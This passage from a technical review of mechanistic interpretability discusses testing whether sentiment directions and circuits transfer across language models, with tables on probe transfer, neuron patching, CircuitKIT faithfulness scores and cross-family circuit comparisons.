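The transferred probe keeps 87% of the above-chance AUROC (0.39 of 0.45), and steering keeps 65% of the effect. The largest control effect is 6 points, 23% of the transferred direction's effect, so the claim passes. The direct map does nearly as well, so the result doesn't depend on joint fitting. The untrained copy still reaches an AUROC of 0.66, presumably because words like "awful" are recognizable even in random activations. Some of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on a learned concept of sentiment.

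Passing both tests supports the claim that W shares the direction and its effect, but steering only shows that adding the direction is sufficient to change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing sparse autoencoder latents for sufficiency, necessity and specificity, and these checks apply equally well here. A feature is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour, and specific if its effects match the concept without including others.

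Three more hypothetical models show how the test can fail.

| Held-out model (hypothetical) | Own AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Own steering | Transferred steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.94 | 0.90 | 5 points | 4 points |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.58 | 41 points | 4 points |
| Z | 0.54 | 0.53 | 3 points | 2 points |

Model X passes only the reading test. It has the information in a direction that matches the mapped one, but steering along either the mapped direction or X's own hardly changes its answers. The claim about representation therefore survives, but the claim about causal role does not, at least at this layer. If steering along X's own direction had worked well, the more likely explanation would be that the map preserved the information used for probing but lost what is necessary for steering.

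Model Y has a sentiment direction that works for both reading and steering, but the transferred one fails. The map may be at fault, so the researcher can first check whether other well-established concepts transfer to Y, how much variance the map explains on film reviews, and whether mapping directly from a source model to Y works better. If other concepts transfer well and sentiment still does not, Y may represent sentiment in a direction that doesn't correspond to the one in the source models.

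Model Z has no clear sentiment direction of its own, which is evidence against the claim if Z can judge reviews. If it can't, Z falls outside the claim's scope. Yavuz excluded such cases by checking which questions each model could answer before studying its neurons. If Z judges reviews well, the researcher should try other layers, more labelled texts and a nonlinear probe. If only the nonlinear probe finds sentiment, that would count against a single sentiment direction, but not against Z representing sentiment.

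Few published studies run a test like this on jointly aligned models. Kim and Han come closest. They transferred directions for behaviours from several models to an unseen model, and compared them with that model's own directions and with random ones. Most of the other causal evidence comes from mappings fitted separately for each pair of models.

### Agreement built into the space

A shared space trained to make models agree can't by itself prove that they do. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures of sharing may directly reflect the training loss. Results that the training did not reward, such as a change in the held-out model's answers, are better evidence. Training the held-out model's own map still rewards agreement, but on neutral text it doesn't specifically reward aligning sentiment.

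A researcher can also bias the test in favour of the claim, for example by choosing the layer where labelled directions agree best or by leaving out models that fail to connect to the space.

### Models are not independent samples

Even when a claim holds in several held-out models, the evidence may be weaker than it would be if the models were independent. Their training data may overlap, and some descend from the same earlier model. Linguists have a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages can share a feature because of common ancestry or contact, so counting them as independent cases exaggerates the evidence for a universal rule.

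Researchers can detect some of these relationships. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models were trained independently, and finds that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Llama-2-70B. But it counts models trained from scratch by different groups as independent, so two models can pass its tests and still share training text. PhyloLM infers family relationships from outputs by treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's answer as the variant of that gene. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related approach to predict which models fail together. Distances computed with such methods could help researchers choose held-out models that are far from the source models.

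Testing only a few models also limits the conclusion. If a claim passes in all five held-out models, the 95% lower confidence limit for its success rate is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, assuming the five are a random sample of independent models. Leaving out a whole family at a time is better than leaving out one size and keeping the family's other sizes. Shared training data is a problem for claims about neural networks in general, but less so for claims only about models trained on ordinary web text. Monolingual models like those of Zhou and colleagues are useful for the broader claims because their training texts barely overlap.

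### Several explanations for one network

Comparing mechanisms between models is harder when a single model allows several explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its circuits, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

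They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. When they increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope that language models, which have to do many things, are more constrained than these toy networks.

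Language models can also contain structurally different circuits that do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found such circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, these alternatives exist because many different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same output.

Yavuz found neuron-level alternatives in three model families. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about only the first step into the two-step question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", over "Scar".

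| Model | Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never changed the preferred answer. The functional claim that a dozen neurons can divert a two-step answer to its intermediate step therefore holds in all three families for most questions tested. But part of the effect is general disruption, since values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer. The last column shows that there is often no unique set of neurons to look for in another model.

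If researchers find different circuits in two models, each model may contain both circuits. Before concluding that the models differ, researchers should repeat the search within one model, using other random seeds and text samples, to see how much the result varies. They should do the same with sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur when training starts from a different seed.

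### Comparing circuits without a shared space

Researchers can compare circuits across models by finding them separately in each one. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce CircuitKIT, a software library for this kind of work. They apply the same search method to six model families on two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

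Each circuit was tested in two ways. The patching test swaps activations between normal and altered prompts, while the harsher ablation test sets everything outside the circuit to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the full behaviour.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-Than, patching | Greater-Than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
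| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The patching scores suggest that the method works about equally well in every family, but the ablation scores vary widely. Every circuit did better than a random one of the same size. Repeating the search on three data samples gave similar circuits within each model, with an average overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.80 to 0.92.

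However, the circuits are very large because the setting keeps 70% of all components. Two random selections of that size would already overlap by 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, so the circuits are more stable than chance, but by less than the raw overlap suggests. Large circuits may also reveal little about a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing one task's component-level circuit damages an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit.

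The six-family study also doesn't compare components between families, so it supports the claim that each family has a circuit that recovers the behaviour in the patching test, but not the claim that the families share a circuit. Another of the group's experiments shows why this matters. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, three search methods ranked 60 to 67% of the attention heads known from earlier work among their top components. A fourth, CD-T, ranked none of them in its top 15, yet its circuit scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation.

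In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without first naming it. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average and 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more.

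On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit across Pythia sizes and a different one in GPT-2. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B both have high patching scores in CircuitKIT's comparison, so faithful circuits in two families can implement different mechanisms. The low score between families might partly reflect general differences in their activations. A task that both families solve in the same way would be a useful control for this in Sun and Toneva's method.

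Another option is to translate the circuit itself. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a map to predict the importance of each component in a larger model from the importance of each component in a smaller one. For Llama-3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits had an average faithfulness score of 0.44 on tasks left out of the map's training, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random map.

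Scrambling the smaller model's importance scores lowered the result on every task, so the map does use information from that model's circuit. But on one set of science questions, the scrambled scores still gave a result of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real scores, so much of the success on that set came from what the map had learned about the larger model. Transfer was weaker between Llama models further apart in size and much weaker between Qwen2.5 models. Both models in each pair came from the same family, so the results don't show whether a circuit can transfer between families.
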